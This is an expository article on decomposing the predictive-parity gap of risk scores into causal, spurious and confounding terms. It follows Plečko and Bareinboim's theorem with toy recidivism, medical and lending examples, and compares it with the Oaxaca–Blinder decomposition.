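# The causal decomposition of predictive parity

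## Predictive parity and the causal concepts needed to analyse it

Predictive parity is a fairness criterion for risk scores, the numbers that courts, lenders and insurers use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, default or make a claim. A score satisfies it when people with the same score have the same outcome rate across protected groups, such as races or sexes. Suppose a court's tool rates defendants from 1 to 10. If 40% of defendants rated 7 reoffend in one group and 30% in the other, the tool violates predictive parity at that score by ten percentage points.

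The gap matters to whoever has to act on the score. A judge who sees only a 7 cannot tell whether the defendant's risk is 30% or 40%. If she wants to detain defendants with a risk of 35% or more, any single rule for a 7 will be wrong for one group, since she will either release people with a 40% risk or detain people with a 30% risk. She could interpret the score differently for each group, but she would then be using group membership in her decision, which the legal doctrine of disparate treatment prohibits. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) suggests that the people being judged may care more about error rates, since a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely the tool is to mark him as dangerous anyway.

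That difference of interest lay behind a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that Northpointe developed to predict reoffending and that many US courts have used. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS had labelled as high-risk 44.9% of the Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend, against 23.5% of the white ones. Northpointe appealed to predictive parity, replying that similar proportions of the Black and white defendants labelled high-risk did reoffend. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports both the figures and the reply.

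A gap in outcome rates can arise because group membership itself affects the outcome, or because people with the same score differ between groups. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) proved for a simple class of causal models that the gap is exactly the sum of a part from each source.

### The two parities

Write X for the protected attribute, with the value x₀ for a reference group and x₁ for a comparison group. Y is the outcome, and Ŷ ("Y-hat") is the score, a prediction of Y computed from recorded features. Predictive parity is then the statement that Y is independent of X given Ŷ, or Y ⊥ X | Ŷ: for someone who already knows the score, learning the group adds nothing to the forecast. Statisticians also call this property sufficiency. The predictive-parity gap at a score value ŷ is the difference

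P(y | x₁, ŷ) − P(y | x₀, ŷ),

and predictive parity requires it to be zero at every value of the score. With the 40% group as x₁, the gap at a score of 7 is 0.10.

Statistical parity, by contrast, requires Ŷ to be independent of X, so that P(ŷ | x₁) − P(ŷ | x₀) = 0 for every ŷ. If a quarter of one group receives a score of 7, a quarter of the other must too. The condition does not involve the outcome Y, and a tool that assigned scores by lottery would satisfy it.

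Predictive parity imposes two conditions on a yes-or-no prediction such as "high risk". Outcome rates must be equal across groups among the people it flags, and also among the people it does not. A ten-point score must meet ten conditions, one for each score. *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023) reports that COMPAS data fail both conditions for a yes-or-no prediction when men and women are compared. Among people predicted to be risky, 34% of men and 16% of women reoffended. Among those predicted not to be, 11% of men and 7% of women did. COMPAS comes much closer to parity by race. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) gives the example of Black and white defendants with a score of 8, who are equally likely to be rearrested.

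Terminology varies. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used "predictive parity" for equal outcome rates across groups among everyone above a cut-off, and "calibration" for equal rates at each score. Plečko and Bareinboim use "predictive parity" for both, because both are cases of Y ⊥ X | Ŷ that differ in how many levels Ŷ has. Other authors reserve "calibration within groups" for the stricter condition that the outcome rate in each group equals the score read as a probability, so that 70% of people with a score of 0.7 reoffend in either group. If 35% of them reoffend in both groups, the score satisfies predictive parity but is not calibrated, though relabelling 0.7 as 0.35 would fix this.

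The choice between a score and a cut-off matters more, because a calibrated score can produce a flag that violates predictive parity. Suppose a score is calibrated within both groups, and a court flags everyone who scores 0.6 or 0.9, while everyone else scores lower. If half the flagged members of x₁ score 0.6 and half score 0.9, 75% of them reoffend. If four fifths of the flagged members of x₀ score 0.6 and one fifth score 0.9, only 66% of them do. The score has no gap between the groups at any value, but the flag has a gap of nine percentage points because it pools people with different scores, and the mix of scores differs between the groups. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) shows that this difficulty persists even when the scores are the true probabilities, and constructs optimal decision rules that restore parity by using group membership and, where necessary,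 some randomisation. A claim that a tool satisfies predictive parity should therefore specify whether it concerns the score or the flag.

### Why the two parities conflict

A score for the risk of arrest has to run higher in a group whose members police arrest more often. Otherwise, as *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) observes, the same score would stand for different levels of risk. The conflict with statistical parity follows in two lines. The outcome rate in group x₁ is an average of the rates at each score, weighted by how many members of the group have that score:

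P(y | x₁) = Σ P(y | x₁, ŷ) P(ŷ | x₁), summing over all values ŷ.

Predictive parity lets us replace P(y | x₁, ŷ) with P(y | ŷ), and statistical parity lets us replace P(ŷ | x₁) with P(ŷ). The sum then becomes P(y), the outcome rate in the whole population. The same steps give P(y | x₀) = P(y). So if both parities hold, the two groups have the same outcome rate, meaning Y is independent of X.

In the Broward County, Florida, data that ProPublica published, Chouldechova found reoffending rates of 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants. Because these rates differ, no score for that population can satisfy both statistical parity and predictive parity. Giving everyone the same score achieves statistical parity but leaves a predictive-parity gap of twelve points, the whole difference between the groups. Chouldechova also proved that when outcome rates differ between groups, a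 yes-or-no prediction with predictive parity cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups, unless it makes no false positives.

### Structural causal models and potential outcomes

All the quantities so far are frequencies, and we cannot tell from them why the groups differ. To explain the differences, Plečko and Bareinboim use structural causal models, a framework that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Such a model has observed variables, unobserved background factors, an equation for each observed variable that determines its value from other variables and background factors, and a probability distribution over the background factors. One setting of all the background factors is called a unit, which here means a person.

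A toy model of reoffending, with invented numbers, shows the machinery at work. Let X be 0 for x₀ and 1 for x₁, and let W be 1 for a person with a prior conviction. The background factors U₁ and U₂ are independent numbers, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a person's values come from the rules

W = 1 if U₁ < 0.3 + 0.2X, and 0 otherwise;

Y = 1 if U₂ < 0.2 + 0.4W, and 0 otherwise.

Members of x₁ acquire convictions more easily, perhaps because police patrol their neighbourhoods more heavily, and a conviction makes reoffending more likely.

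The potential outcome Yₓ is the value that Y would take for a given person if X were set to x. We find it by replacing the rule that ordinarily determines X with the chosen value, keeping the person's background factors as they are, and solving the remaining equations. Consider someone with U₁ = 0.4 and U₂ = 0.5. With X set to x₀, the threshold for a conviction is 0.3, so he has none. The threshold for reoffending is then 0.2, and he does not reoffend (Yₓ₀ = 0). With X set to x₁, the thresholds become 0.5 and 0.6, so he acquires a conviction and reoffends (Yₓ₁ = 1). Over the whole population, 32% would reoffend under x₀ and 40% under x₁, an average effect of eight percentage points.

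Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for one person. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) stresses that if a defendant belongs to group x₁, we observe his Yₓ₁, but his Yₓ₀ remains hypothetical. Statements about potential outcomes therefore rest on assumptions about the model as well as on data. The framework also assumes that "setting" a person's race or sex makes sense, which some philosophers and social scientists dispute.

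### Mediators, confounders and the standard fairness model

In the toy model, the prior conviction is a mediator, a variable that X influences and that influences Y. A confounder, written Z, also influences Y and is associated with X, but X does not cause it. Age is the usual example in recidivism data. Suppose members of x₁ are younger on average and younger people reoffend more. The observed difference between the groups would then exceed eight points, even though setting X to another value would not change anyone's age.

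Confounders can also hide an effect. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that decides which teachers to fire, and compare teachers who start the year with weak classes to those who start with strong ones. The firing rate is 5.8% in both groups, so statistical parity holds. But the location of the school affects both the level of the class and the firing decision. The system would fire 13% of teachers if they all had weak classes, and about 4.4% if they all had strong ones.

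Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, sort the variables of such problems into a template called the standard fairness model. Their later paper adds the score to it. For the Broward County data, the template looks like this:

| Symbol | Role | Recidivism example |
|---|---|---|
| X | Protected attribute | Race |
| Z | Confounders | Age, sex |
| W | Mediators | Juvenile offences, prior offences, degree of the charge |
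| Y | Outcome | Reoffending within two years |
| Ŷ | Score | The tool's prediction of reoffending |

Arrows run from both X and Z to W, Y and Ŷ, and from W to Y and Ŷ. A dashed two-headed arrow between X and Z marks an association whose origin the model does not explain. X can thus be connected with the outcome or the score directly, indirectly through the mediators, or spuriously through the confounders. The template does not specify how the variables within W or Z relate to one another, so an analyst need not decide whether juvenile offences influence the degree of a later charge.

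An arrow allows for an influence but does not assert one. The substantive assumptions are in the missing arrows. For instance, the model has no arrow between Y and Ŷ, so it assumes that the score and the outcome do not affect each other, although both depend on the same recorded features. This assumption fails if judges detain people with high scores and detention changes whether they reoffend. The model also assumes that there is no hidden confounding between its groups of variables. An unrecorded drug addiction that led to both earlier convictions and later offences would violate this assumption.

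### From statistical parity to predictive parity

Sewall Wright developed path analysis in the 1920s and 1930s to trace associations along separate causal paths in linear models. In 2001 Pearl extended the approach to equations of any form, splitting the total effect of one variable on another into a direct and an indirect part. However, a total effect excludes confounding, which often produces group disparities. In *Fairness in Decision-Making*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) imagine a company that hires on education alone, in a society where education reduces religious participation. Hiring outcomes for believers and non-believers differ as much as possible, yet every test for an effect of religion on hiring returns zero.

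Their remedy, the causal explanation formula, splits the whole observed disparity into direct, indirect and spurious effects. The direct effect comes from changing X while the mediators stay as they would have been under x₀. The indirect effect comes from changing the mediators alone. The spurious effect compares the two groups with X set to the same value in both, so that only differences in their confounders remain. Applied to a score, the formula reads

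P(ŷ | x₁) − P(ŷ | x₀) = direct − indirect − spurious,

with minus signs because the indirect and spurious effects describe the reverse change, from x₁ to x₀. Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate what such a split can reveal with graduate admissions at Berkeley, where men were 14 points more likely to gain admission. One model that reproduces the figure has no direct effect of gender at all. Being male raises the chance of applying to a science department by 20 points, applying there raises the chance of admission by 70, and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The three measures remain in use, for example in the analysis of recidivism scores in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025).

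The formula could not explain disparities within a subgroup defined by its outcome, such as defendants who do not reoffend. Zhang and Bareinboim took up that case in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (also 2018). They describe a population in which race, prior convictions and a demographic trait always coincide, and three classifiers that each use only one of these. All three have the same gap in false positive rates, the largest possible, although only one uses race directly. To tell them apart, Zhang and Bareinboim defined direct, indirect and spurious effects among people with a given true outcome. Their direct measure, for example, is how the prediction for a white defendant who does not reoffend would change if the classifier received a different race but the same record and demographics. They proved that the error-rate gap splits into the three effects just as the statistical-parity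 gap does, whatever the form of the classifier. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) distinguishes these measures from the earlier causal notions it covers because they involve both Y and Ŷ.

The predictive-parity gap compares outcomes at a fixed prediction, whereas an error rate compares predictions at a fixed outcome. The designer of a score chooses how it depends on X, Z and W, and so determines which people receive a score of 7. Plečko and Bareinboim gave the first decomposition of this gap that doesn't assume a particular form for the equations. It has two terms, causal and spurious, rather than separate direct, indirect and spurious effects. The causal term is the average effect on the outcome of changing x₀ to x₁ among members of x₁ with the given score. The spurious term is the difference in expected outcome under x₀ between people who would receive that score as members of x₁ and people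 who would receive it as members of x₀.

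## The two-term formula and its proof

Plečko and Bareinboim prove their theorem for the standard fairness model without its confounders, so that X is connected with the outcome and the score only directly and through the mediators. Then, at every score ŷ that some members of both groups receive,

P(y | x₁, ŷ) − P(y | x₀, ŷ) = [P(yₓ₁ | x₁, ŷ) − P(yₓ₀ | x₁, ŷ)] + [P(yₓ₀ | ŷₓ₁) − P(yₓ₀ | ŷₓ₀)].

The first bracket is the causal term and the second is the spurious term. The subscript means the same thing for the score as for the outcome, so ŷₓ₀ means that a person would receive the score ŷ if X were set to x₀. Changing X can change the score either because it changes the record from which the court computes the score or because X is itself an input.

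### The four quantities in words

A variant of the toy model from the previous section gives each quantity a number. Convictions follow the same rule as before, W = 1 if U₁ < 0.3 + 0.2X, but group membership now also has a direct effect of ten percentage points on reoffending:

Y = 1 if U₂ < 0.2 + 0.4W + 0.1X, and 0 otherwise.

The court flags everyone who has a prior conviction. Among the people it flags, 70% of x₁ and 60% of x₀ reoffend, so the gap is ten points. The formula builds this gap from four rates:

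- P(yₓ₁ | x₁, ŷ) is the reoffending rate of flagged members of x₁ as things are, 70%.
- P(yₓ₀ | x₁, ŷ) is the rate that these same people would have had as members of x₀. All of them have U₁ below 0.5. Three fifths have U₁ below 0.3, so they would have a conviction in either group, and 60% of them would reoffend under x₀. The other two fifths would have no conviction, and 20% of them would reoffend. The average is 44%.
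- P(yₓ₀ | ŷₓ₁) concerns everyone in the population, from either group, whom the court would flag if they belonged to x₁. It is the rate at which they would reoffend under x₀. These are again the people with U₁ below 0.5, so the rate is again 44%.
- P(yₓ₀ | ŷₓ₀) concerns everyone whom the court would flag if they belonged to x₀, and is likewise their reoffending rate under x₀. They have U₁ below 0.3, and the rate is 60%.

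The causal term is 70 − 44 = 26 points and the spurious term is 44 − 60 = −16 points, which sum to 10 points.

The causal term compares the same set of people under two conditions. It therefore counts as causal under a principle from the statisticians Frangakis and Rubin, that a causal effect compares potential outcomes for the same set of individuals. *Informed decision-making* sets out this principle in a discussion of clinical trials. The spurious term compares two different sets of people under one condition. Everyone's group stays the same between the 44% and the 60%, and only the rule for choosing whose outcomes we average changes.

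A spurious term arises even without confounders because the comparison holds the score fixed, and X influences the score. Comparing people with equal values of a variable that X affects can create an association between X and the other causes of that variable. A catalogue of "bad controls" on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice covers this kind of mistake. In the toy model, U₁ has the same distribution in both groups overall, but among people with convictions it ranges up to 0.5 in x₁ and only up to 0.3 in x₀.

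### The proof

Everyone in x₁ already has X equal to x₁, so their actual outcomes and scores are their potential outcomes and scores under x₁. The same holds for x₀. This rule, which the causal literature calls consistency, lets us write the gap as

P(yₓ₁ | x₁, ŷₓ₁) − P(yₓ₀ | x₀, ŷₓ₀).

The two expressions differ in three places: the value of X under which we assess the outcome, the value under which we assess the score, and the group to which the people actually belong. The proof changes these one at a time. It adds and subtracts P(yₓ₀ | x₁, ŷₓ₁), and then adds and subtracts P(yₓ₀ | x₁, ŷₓ₀). The gap becomes the sum of three differences:

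Causal: P(yₓ₁ | x₁, ŷₓ₁) − P(yₓ₀ | x₁, ŷₓ₁)

Spurious: P(yₓ₀ | x₁, ŷₓ₁) − P(yₓ₀ | x₁, ŷₓ₀)

Confounding: P(yₓ₀ | x₁, ŷₓ₀) − P(yₓ₀ | x₀, ŷₓ₀)

The argument so far uses only consistency and arithmetic, so the three-part split holds with or without confounders, provided that each quantity exists. The causal difference is already the first bracket of the theorem, because ŷₓ₁ and ŷ are the same for members of x₁.

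Both halves of the confounding difference measure how often people who would receive the score ŷ as members of x₀ would reoffend as members of x₀. They differ only in the group to which these people actually belong. If there are no confounders, X is independent of the potential outcomes and scores, so the two halves are equal and the difference is zero. For the same reason, we can drop the condition x₁ from both halves of the spurious difference, which turns it into the second bracket of the theorem.

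X must be independent of the potential outcomes and potential scores taken together. Plečko and Bareinboim's proof spells out only that each potential outcome Yₓ is independent of X, which would not be enough by itself. Suppose that under x₀, half of each group would reoffend and the court would flag half of each group. In group x₁, the court would flag exactly the people who would reoffend, while in group x₀ the flag is unrelated to reoffending. X is then independent of Yₓ₀ and Ŷₓ₀ separately, but the confounding difference is 100% − 50% = 50 percentage points.

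The paper's model excludes such a case, so the theorem holds. In the model, X depends on its own background factor, while the potential outcomes and scores depend on the remaining background factors. Since these are independent of X's factor, everything computed from them is jointly independent of X.

### Scores built from consequences of the outcome

The last step also needs only joint independence. The proof doesn't depend on whether an arrow connects Y and Ŷ, or on its direction, so the theorem extends beyond the graph for which Plečko and Bareinboim state it, to cases they do not discuss.

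In medical diagnosis, Y influences Ŷ, because the outcome is a disease the patient already has and the score comes from symptoms the disease produces. Suppose a disease would affect half the population under x₁ and a fifth of it under x₀, and everyone who would be ill under x₀ would also be ill under x₁. A symptom appears in 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people, whatever their group, and a clinic flags everyone with the symptom.

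Of 1,000 members of x₁, 500 are ill. The symptom appears in 400 of these and in 100 of the healthy, so the clinic flags 500 people, 80% of whom are ill. Of 1,000 members of x₀, 200 are ill. The symptom appears in 160 of these and in 160 of the healthy, so 50% of the people flagged are ill. The gap is 30 points. The causal term depends on how many of the 500 flagged members of x₁ would have been ill as members of x₀. Of the original 1,000 members of x₁, 200 would have been, and 80% of those 200 have the symptom, which makes 160 people, or 32% of the flagged. The causal term is therefore 80 − 32 = 48 points. The spurious term is 32 − 50 = −18 points, and the two terms sum to 30, as the theorem requires.

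The blog's list of bad controls also includes comparisons at a fixed value of something that Y influences, though these do not mislead when X has no effect on Y. The decomposition is consistent with this exception. If group membership had no effect on anyone's health, the disease would be equally common under x₀ and x₁, group membership would not affect anyone's symptoms either, and both terms would be zero.

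The extension also covers a score that influences the outcome, as when judges detain people with high scores and detention prevents offences. But Yₓ₀ then includes the effect of whatever score the person would have received as a member of x₀. The causal term therefore includes part of the tool's influence on the outcome.

### What confounders add

Plečko and Bareinboim leave confounders out of the theorem for clarity. They say in a footnote that "the essence of the argument is unchanged" when confounders are present, but whether this is true depends on the score.

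In a hypothetical population, group membership has no effect on anything. Young people make up 60% of the defendants in x₁ and 20% of those in x₀. Half of the young defendants and a fifth of the older ones reoffend. A tool gives everyone the same score, so the reoffending rate at that score is 38% in x₁ and 26% in x₀, a gap of 12 percentage points. The causal term is zero because changing a defendant's group would not change whether he reoffends. The spurious term is zero because changing his group would not change his score. The confounding term accounts for the whole gap. The two-term formula omits this term, so it would give a gap of zero.

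In this example, the confounding term is Zhang and Bareinboim's spurious effect. When scores vary, the term is the same comparison restricted to people who would receive the score ŷ as members of x₀. Plečko and Bareinboim estimate that age and sex, the confounders in the Broward County data, account for about three percentage points of the racial difference in reoffending, so the simplification omits confounding that is present in their own application.

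The footnote is nevertheless correct for an efficient predictor, which is a score equal to the true expected outcome given X and all the recorded features. The paper does not include the proof, but it is short. Suppose a member of x₁ of a given age would have a certain criminal record as a member of x₀. Since the model has no hidden confounding, under x₀ she would reoffend with the same probability as an actual member of x₀ with that age and record. An efficient predictor would give her that probability as her score under x₀. So among members of x₁ who would score 0.3 under x₀, 30% would reoffend under x₀. Among actual members of x₀ who score 0.3, 30% also reoffend. The confounding term is the difference between these two rates, so it is zero.

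For example, if the designer of the crude tool replaced its single score with 0.5 for young defendants and 0.2 for older ones, the score would be efficient and the gap would disappear. The argument would fail if there were an unrecorded confounder, because two people with the same recorded age and criminal record could then have different risks depending on their group.

If a score is not efficient and there are confounders, the confounding term returns to the formula. The spurious term must also stay conditional on membership of x₁, because the people in x₁ who would receive a given score may differ from those in the whole population who would. Predictive parity then requires the spurious term to offset the causal and confounding terms combined, so offsetting the causal term alone would still leave a gap.

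We can recover the two-term formula by applying it separately at each value of the confounders. Among defendants of the same age and sex, X is again independent of the potential outcomes and scores, so the theorem holds exactly within each class. However, the gap in the whole population is not generally an average of the gaps within classes, because at a given score the two groups can contain different proportions of young and old defendants. This happened under the crude tool, where the gap was zero within each age class but 12 points overall.

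The confounding term is also easy to miss in calculations. Plečko and Bareinboim checked their theorem on simulated data by sorting people into twenty bins by score. In each bin, they estimated how the members of x₁ would have fared under x₀, and used the difference between that estimate and the actual outcomes of the members of x₀ as the spurious term. The causal and spurious terms then add up to the gap in any data set, because the estimate appears in both with opposite signs and cancels. Their simulation had no confounders, so there was no confounding term to miss. In data with confounders, the method would include the confounding term in the spurious one, and the total would still equal the gap.

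### Taking the other group as the base

The causal term in the theorem is an effect on members of x₁. We could equally ask how the outcomes of x₀ members with the score ŷ would change if they belonged to x₁. To get that version, apply the theorem with the names of the groups exchanged and reverse all the signs:

P(y | x₁, ŷ) − P(y | x₀, ŷ) = [P(yₓ₁ | x₀, ŷ) − P(yₓ₀ | x₀, ŷ)] + [P(yₓ₁ | ŷₓ₁) − P(yₓ₁ | ŷₓ₀)].

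Plečko and Bareinboim do not give this second split, but it needs no assumption that theirs does not. Its causal term is an effect on x₀ members, and its spurious term compares outcomes under x₁ instead of x₀. In the toy model of reoffending, the two versions give the following results in percentage points:

| Defendants | Gap | Causal term, base x₁ | Spurious term, base x₁ | Causal term, base x₀ | Spurious term, base x₀ |
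|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 26 | −16 | 10 | 0 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 10 | 0 | 21 | −11 |

Both versions are correct, but for flagged defendants one has a large effect of group membership that selection partly offsets, while the other has a modest effect and no selection. X most affects people with U₁ between 0.3 and 0.5, because they acquire a conviction as members of x₁ but not as members of x₀. The court flags these people in x₁, which raises the average effect among the flagged there, but does not flag them in x₀, which is why the pattern reverses in the second row.

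The two versions agree whenever the average effect of X, among people with a given score, is the same for members of x₁ and members of x₀. Constant effects guarantee this, as in a linear model of a continuous outcome. But with a yes-or-no outcome, an effect is unlikely to be the same for every person unless it is zero. If the effect on the reoffending rate is ten percentage points, some people would change from not reoffending to reoffending and most would not change, so agreement depends on how common such people are in each group at that score.

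Economists know this problem from the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which two 1973 papers introduced and labour economists use to study wage gaps. It splits the difference in average pay between men and women into a part due to their characteristics, such as work experience, and a part due to how the labour market rewards those characteristics. *Decomposition Methods in Economics* (Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo, 2010) derives it using the same step as the proof above, adding and subtracting the average wage that one group would earn under the other group's pay structure. The difference in rewards corresponds to the causal term and the difference in characteristics to the spurious term.

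The formula resembles the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition more in its algebra than in its content. Oaxaca and Blinder's method compares men's and women's pay at given characteristics, so it leaves out any effect of sex on pay through experience. The causal term includes effects through mediators.

An analyst of wages must choose whose pay structure to use as the reference. In US data for 2000, Fortin and colleagues put the gap between men's and women's average log wages at 0.233, meaning that men earned roughly a quarter more. With men's pay structure as the reference, characteristics account for 0.197 of the gap, and the remaining 0.036 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With women's pay structure as the reference, characteristics account for less, and the remainder becomes statistically significant. The same data could therefore be used to argue for or against the existence of unequal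 rewards. Fortin and colleagues conclude that there is no right answer and that the choice depends on which counterfactual is meaningful for the question. They interpret each reference as giving the average effect on members of a different group, and these averages differ unless effects are uniform.

Changing the reference group can reverse the sign of a component. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) shows this with hospital records. Among 816 intensive-care patients with moderately raised heart rates, mortality was 3.5 points higher for men than for women. With women as the reference, differences in age, vital signs and other measurements at admission contributed 2.1 points to the gap. With men as the reference, they contributed −0.7 points, which would suggest that men arrived in slightly better condition, but this figure was not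 statistically distinguishable from zero. Across 139 subsets of the records, linear regression produced a sign change in at least one component in 27 subsets, and the reversal was significant at the 5% level in two of them. TabPFN, a pre-trained transformer for tabular data, produced sign changes in 76 subsets, with significant reversals in 19. The paper also proves that reversals can occur with the linear method even when data are unlimited, so small samples do not fully explain them.

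Similar reversals are possible in the decomposition of predictive parity. The causal term can change sign only if X raises the outcome for some people and lowers it for others. The spurious term can change sign even if X affects everyone in the same direction. It equals the gap minus the causal term, so it changes sign whenever the gap lies between the two causal terms. With a gap of ten points and causal terms of 26 for x₁ and 5 for x₀, the spurious terms would be −16 and +5. An analyst using the x₁ term would report that selection narrows the gap, while one using the x₀ term would report that selection widens it.

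Economists have tried to avoid the choice by averaging the two versions or by adding a third component for the interaction. For predictive parity, the interaction version would combine the causal term for x₀ with the spurious term under x₀, and add the difference between the two causal terms. For the flagged defendants above, this gives 10 − 16 + 16 = 10. Unlike an average, it shows both causal terms. Quintero and colleagues object that a small average can come from two small components or two large ones of opposite sign, and they advise analysts always to report the results under both references. That advice also applies to predictive parity, unless the question specifies a group. If a court wants to know how much of the reoffending among flagged members of x₁ is due to their membership, the version with x₁ as the base gives the answer.

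## The causal term: how far it is fixed by the world

The causal term is an average of effects on individual people. For a person u, the effect of belonging to x₁ rather than x₀ is the difference between two potential outcomes, yₓ₁(u) − yₓ₀(u). Plečko and Bareinboim expand the term as a weighted sum of these differences:

P(yₓ₁ | x₁, ŷ) − P(yₓ₀ | x₁, ŷ) = Σ [yₓ₁(u) − yₓ₀(u)] P(u | x₁, ŷ), summing over all people u.

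The weight P(u | x₁, ŷ) is the probability that someone drawn at random from the members of x₁ with score ŷ is person u. It is zero for members of x₀ and for anyone with a different score.

When the outcome is yes or no, an individual effect is 1 if the person would have the outcome only as a member of x₁, −1 if only as a member of x₀, and 0 if group membership makes no difference. In the toy model, the causal term for flagged defendants is 26 points because 26 of every 100 flagged members of x₁ would reoffend only as members of x₁, and the other 74 have an effect of 0. The 26 consist of six of the 60 who would have a conviction in either group and 20 of the other 40.

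Of the 100, 70 reoffend, and 26 of those 70 (37%) would not have reoffended as members of x₀. Pearl calls this share the probability of necessity. Plečko and Bareinboim derive it in *Causal Fairness Analysis* by averaging the individual effects over members of x₁ who have the outcome.

### Individual effects and their weights

Plečko and Bareinboim argue that after we select people by group and score, the causal term "no longer depends on the constructed predictor" but only on the mechanism that produces the outcome. They conclude that the score's designer controls only the spurious term.

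This is right about the individual effects, which the underlying system fixes. The designer doesn't write the equations for convictions or reoffending, so she cannot change what a given defendant would do as a member of either group. But she decides which records receive a score of 7, and so whose effects are averaged at that score. The phrase "after we select people" excludes that choice, which is the part of the term she controls.

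In an invented example, half of each group has a trait T. Among people with T, membership of x₁ raises the outcome rate from 0.2 to 0.6. Among people without it, the rate is 0.2 in either group. The causal term depends on the score even though everyone's potential outcomes stay the same. If the score records whether someone has T, the term is 0.4 for people with T and 0 for people without it. If everyone receives the same score, the term is 0.2. If the score records T correctly for three quarters of the people with it and three quarters of those without it, the term is 0.3 at one score value and 0.1 at the other.

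The designer's freedom is limited because she can sort people only by their records. If T is unrecorded and unrelated to anything in the record, the causal term is 0.2 for every score she could build. The term is the same for all possible scores only when the average effect is the same in every group that the recorded features can distinguish.

A linear model meets this condition. Suppose membership in group x₁ raises a mediator by 2 units, each unit of the mediator raises the outcome by 3, and membership adds 1 directly. The effect on every person is then 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, so the causal term is 7 at every score. Plečko and Bareinboim state this result for efficient predictors, but only their formula for the spurious term requires the predictor to be efficient.

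Effects vary between people in the model simulated to check the theorem. Its two mediators multiply each other in the equation for the outcome, and the square of the first appears in the equation for the second. The equations imply that membership of x₁ raises the outcome by 1.49 for a person whose background factors for both mediators are average, and by 2.46 for a person two standard deviations above average on both. A score that ranks people by expected outcome puts the second person near the top, so the causal term is larger there.

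Researchers who analyse randomised experiments deliberately use such variation. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, sort participants by a machine-learned prediction of how much a treatment will affect them, then estimate the average effect in each group. The groups and their average effects depend on which random half of the data was used to train the prediction, so they repeat the procedure over many random splits and report the median. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) defines the group effect as the expected difference between the two potential outcomes among people whose score falls in a given range. The causal term has the same form, restricted to members of x₁. But a risk score is built to predict outcomes,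 so it separates people with large effects from people with small ones only by accident.

### The average that no designer can change

Although the designer can move the causal effect from one score value to another, she cannot change its average. If we weight the term at each score by the share of x₁ members who receive that score, then

Σ P(ŷ | x₁) × (causal term at ŷ) = E[Yₓ₁ − Yₓ₀ | x₁], summing over all values ŷ.

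Plečko and Bareinboim do not state this identity, but it follows from their expansion. In the sum, person u's effect has total weight Σ P(ŷ | x₁) P(u | x₁, ŷ). By the law of total probability, this equals P(u | x₁), which does not involve the score. The right-hand side is known as the effect of treatment on the treated, where the "treatment" is membership of x₁. The proof holds with or without confounders, and if there are none, the right-hand side is also the average effect in the whole population.

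In the toy model, the court flags half of x₁, and the causal term is 26 points for the flagged and 10 for the rest, an average of 18. Membership also raises reoffending by 18 points on average, from 32% under x₀ to 50% under x₁. In the example with trait T, the causal term averages 0.2 under all three scores. If another score gave 30% of x₁ a causal term of 0.4, the other 70% would have to average about 0.11.

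The weights have to come from x₁. In their simulation, Plečko and Bareinboim report an "integrated" causal term, which is the simple average over twenty bins, each containing 5% of the whole sample. This average depends on both groups' scores and can change when the score does. If the toy model's two groups are equal in size, the court flags 40% of the population, and the same calculation gives 16.4 points instead of 18.

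The identity also includes scores that no member of x₀ receives. In the trait example, an efficient predictor gives 0.6 to members of x₁ who have T and 0.2 to everyone else. At 0.6 the causal term is 0.4, but the predictive-parity gap is undefined because no one in x₀ has that score. At 0.2 both the causal term and the gap are zero. The predictor therefore satisfies predictive parity at the only score both groups receive, even though membership of x₁ raises the outcome rate by 0.2 on average.

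An average near zero may hide large effects in opposite directions. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies, under randomly assigned names that signalled race and sex. On average, employers contacted men and women equally often. But the gap between the sexes had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies, with some favouring men and others women. A tool that predicted contact from the company's identity could therefore have positive causal terms at some scores and negative ones at others, while a tool that ignored the company might have causal terms close to zero.

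Distinctively Black names, by contrast, reduced the chance of contact by an average of 2.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9 across companies. Kline and colleagues could not rule out that every company at least weakly favoured white names. The worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. The causal effect of race could therefore look widespread and mild, or concentrated and severe, depending on which features a designer chooses.

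This allows selective reporting. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a hypothetical startup that is 9.2 percentage points less likely to hire women because of their sex, though the effect disappears among the most educated applicants. The company truthfully tells a court that it mostly cares about highly educated people and does not discriminate among them. Someone defending a risk score could similarly report the causal term only at the one score where it is small. The average over x₁ is harder to manipulate because it does not depend on how the score sorts people.

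### When predictions change outcomes

All of this assumes that the score does not influence the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys cases where it does. A bank may charge higher interest to customers with a high predicted risk of default, which makes default more likely. Some US school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help, so that more of them graduate.

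Here the designer can also change the individual effects. Suppose 30% of the people in x₁ would default at the standard interest rate, but only 20% of them would if they belonged to x₀. The effect of membership is then 10 percentage points. A bank introduces a tool that rates them all as high-risk because of their group or its consequences for their records, and would have rated them all as low-risk if they belonged to x₀. If the bank charges high-risk customers a higher interest rate and this raises defaults to 35%, the effect becomes 15 points. If the bank instead offers them budgeting advice that lowers defaults to 25%, the effect is 5 points. The averaging identity holds under each policy, but the average now depends on the policy.

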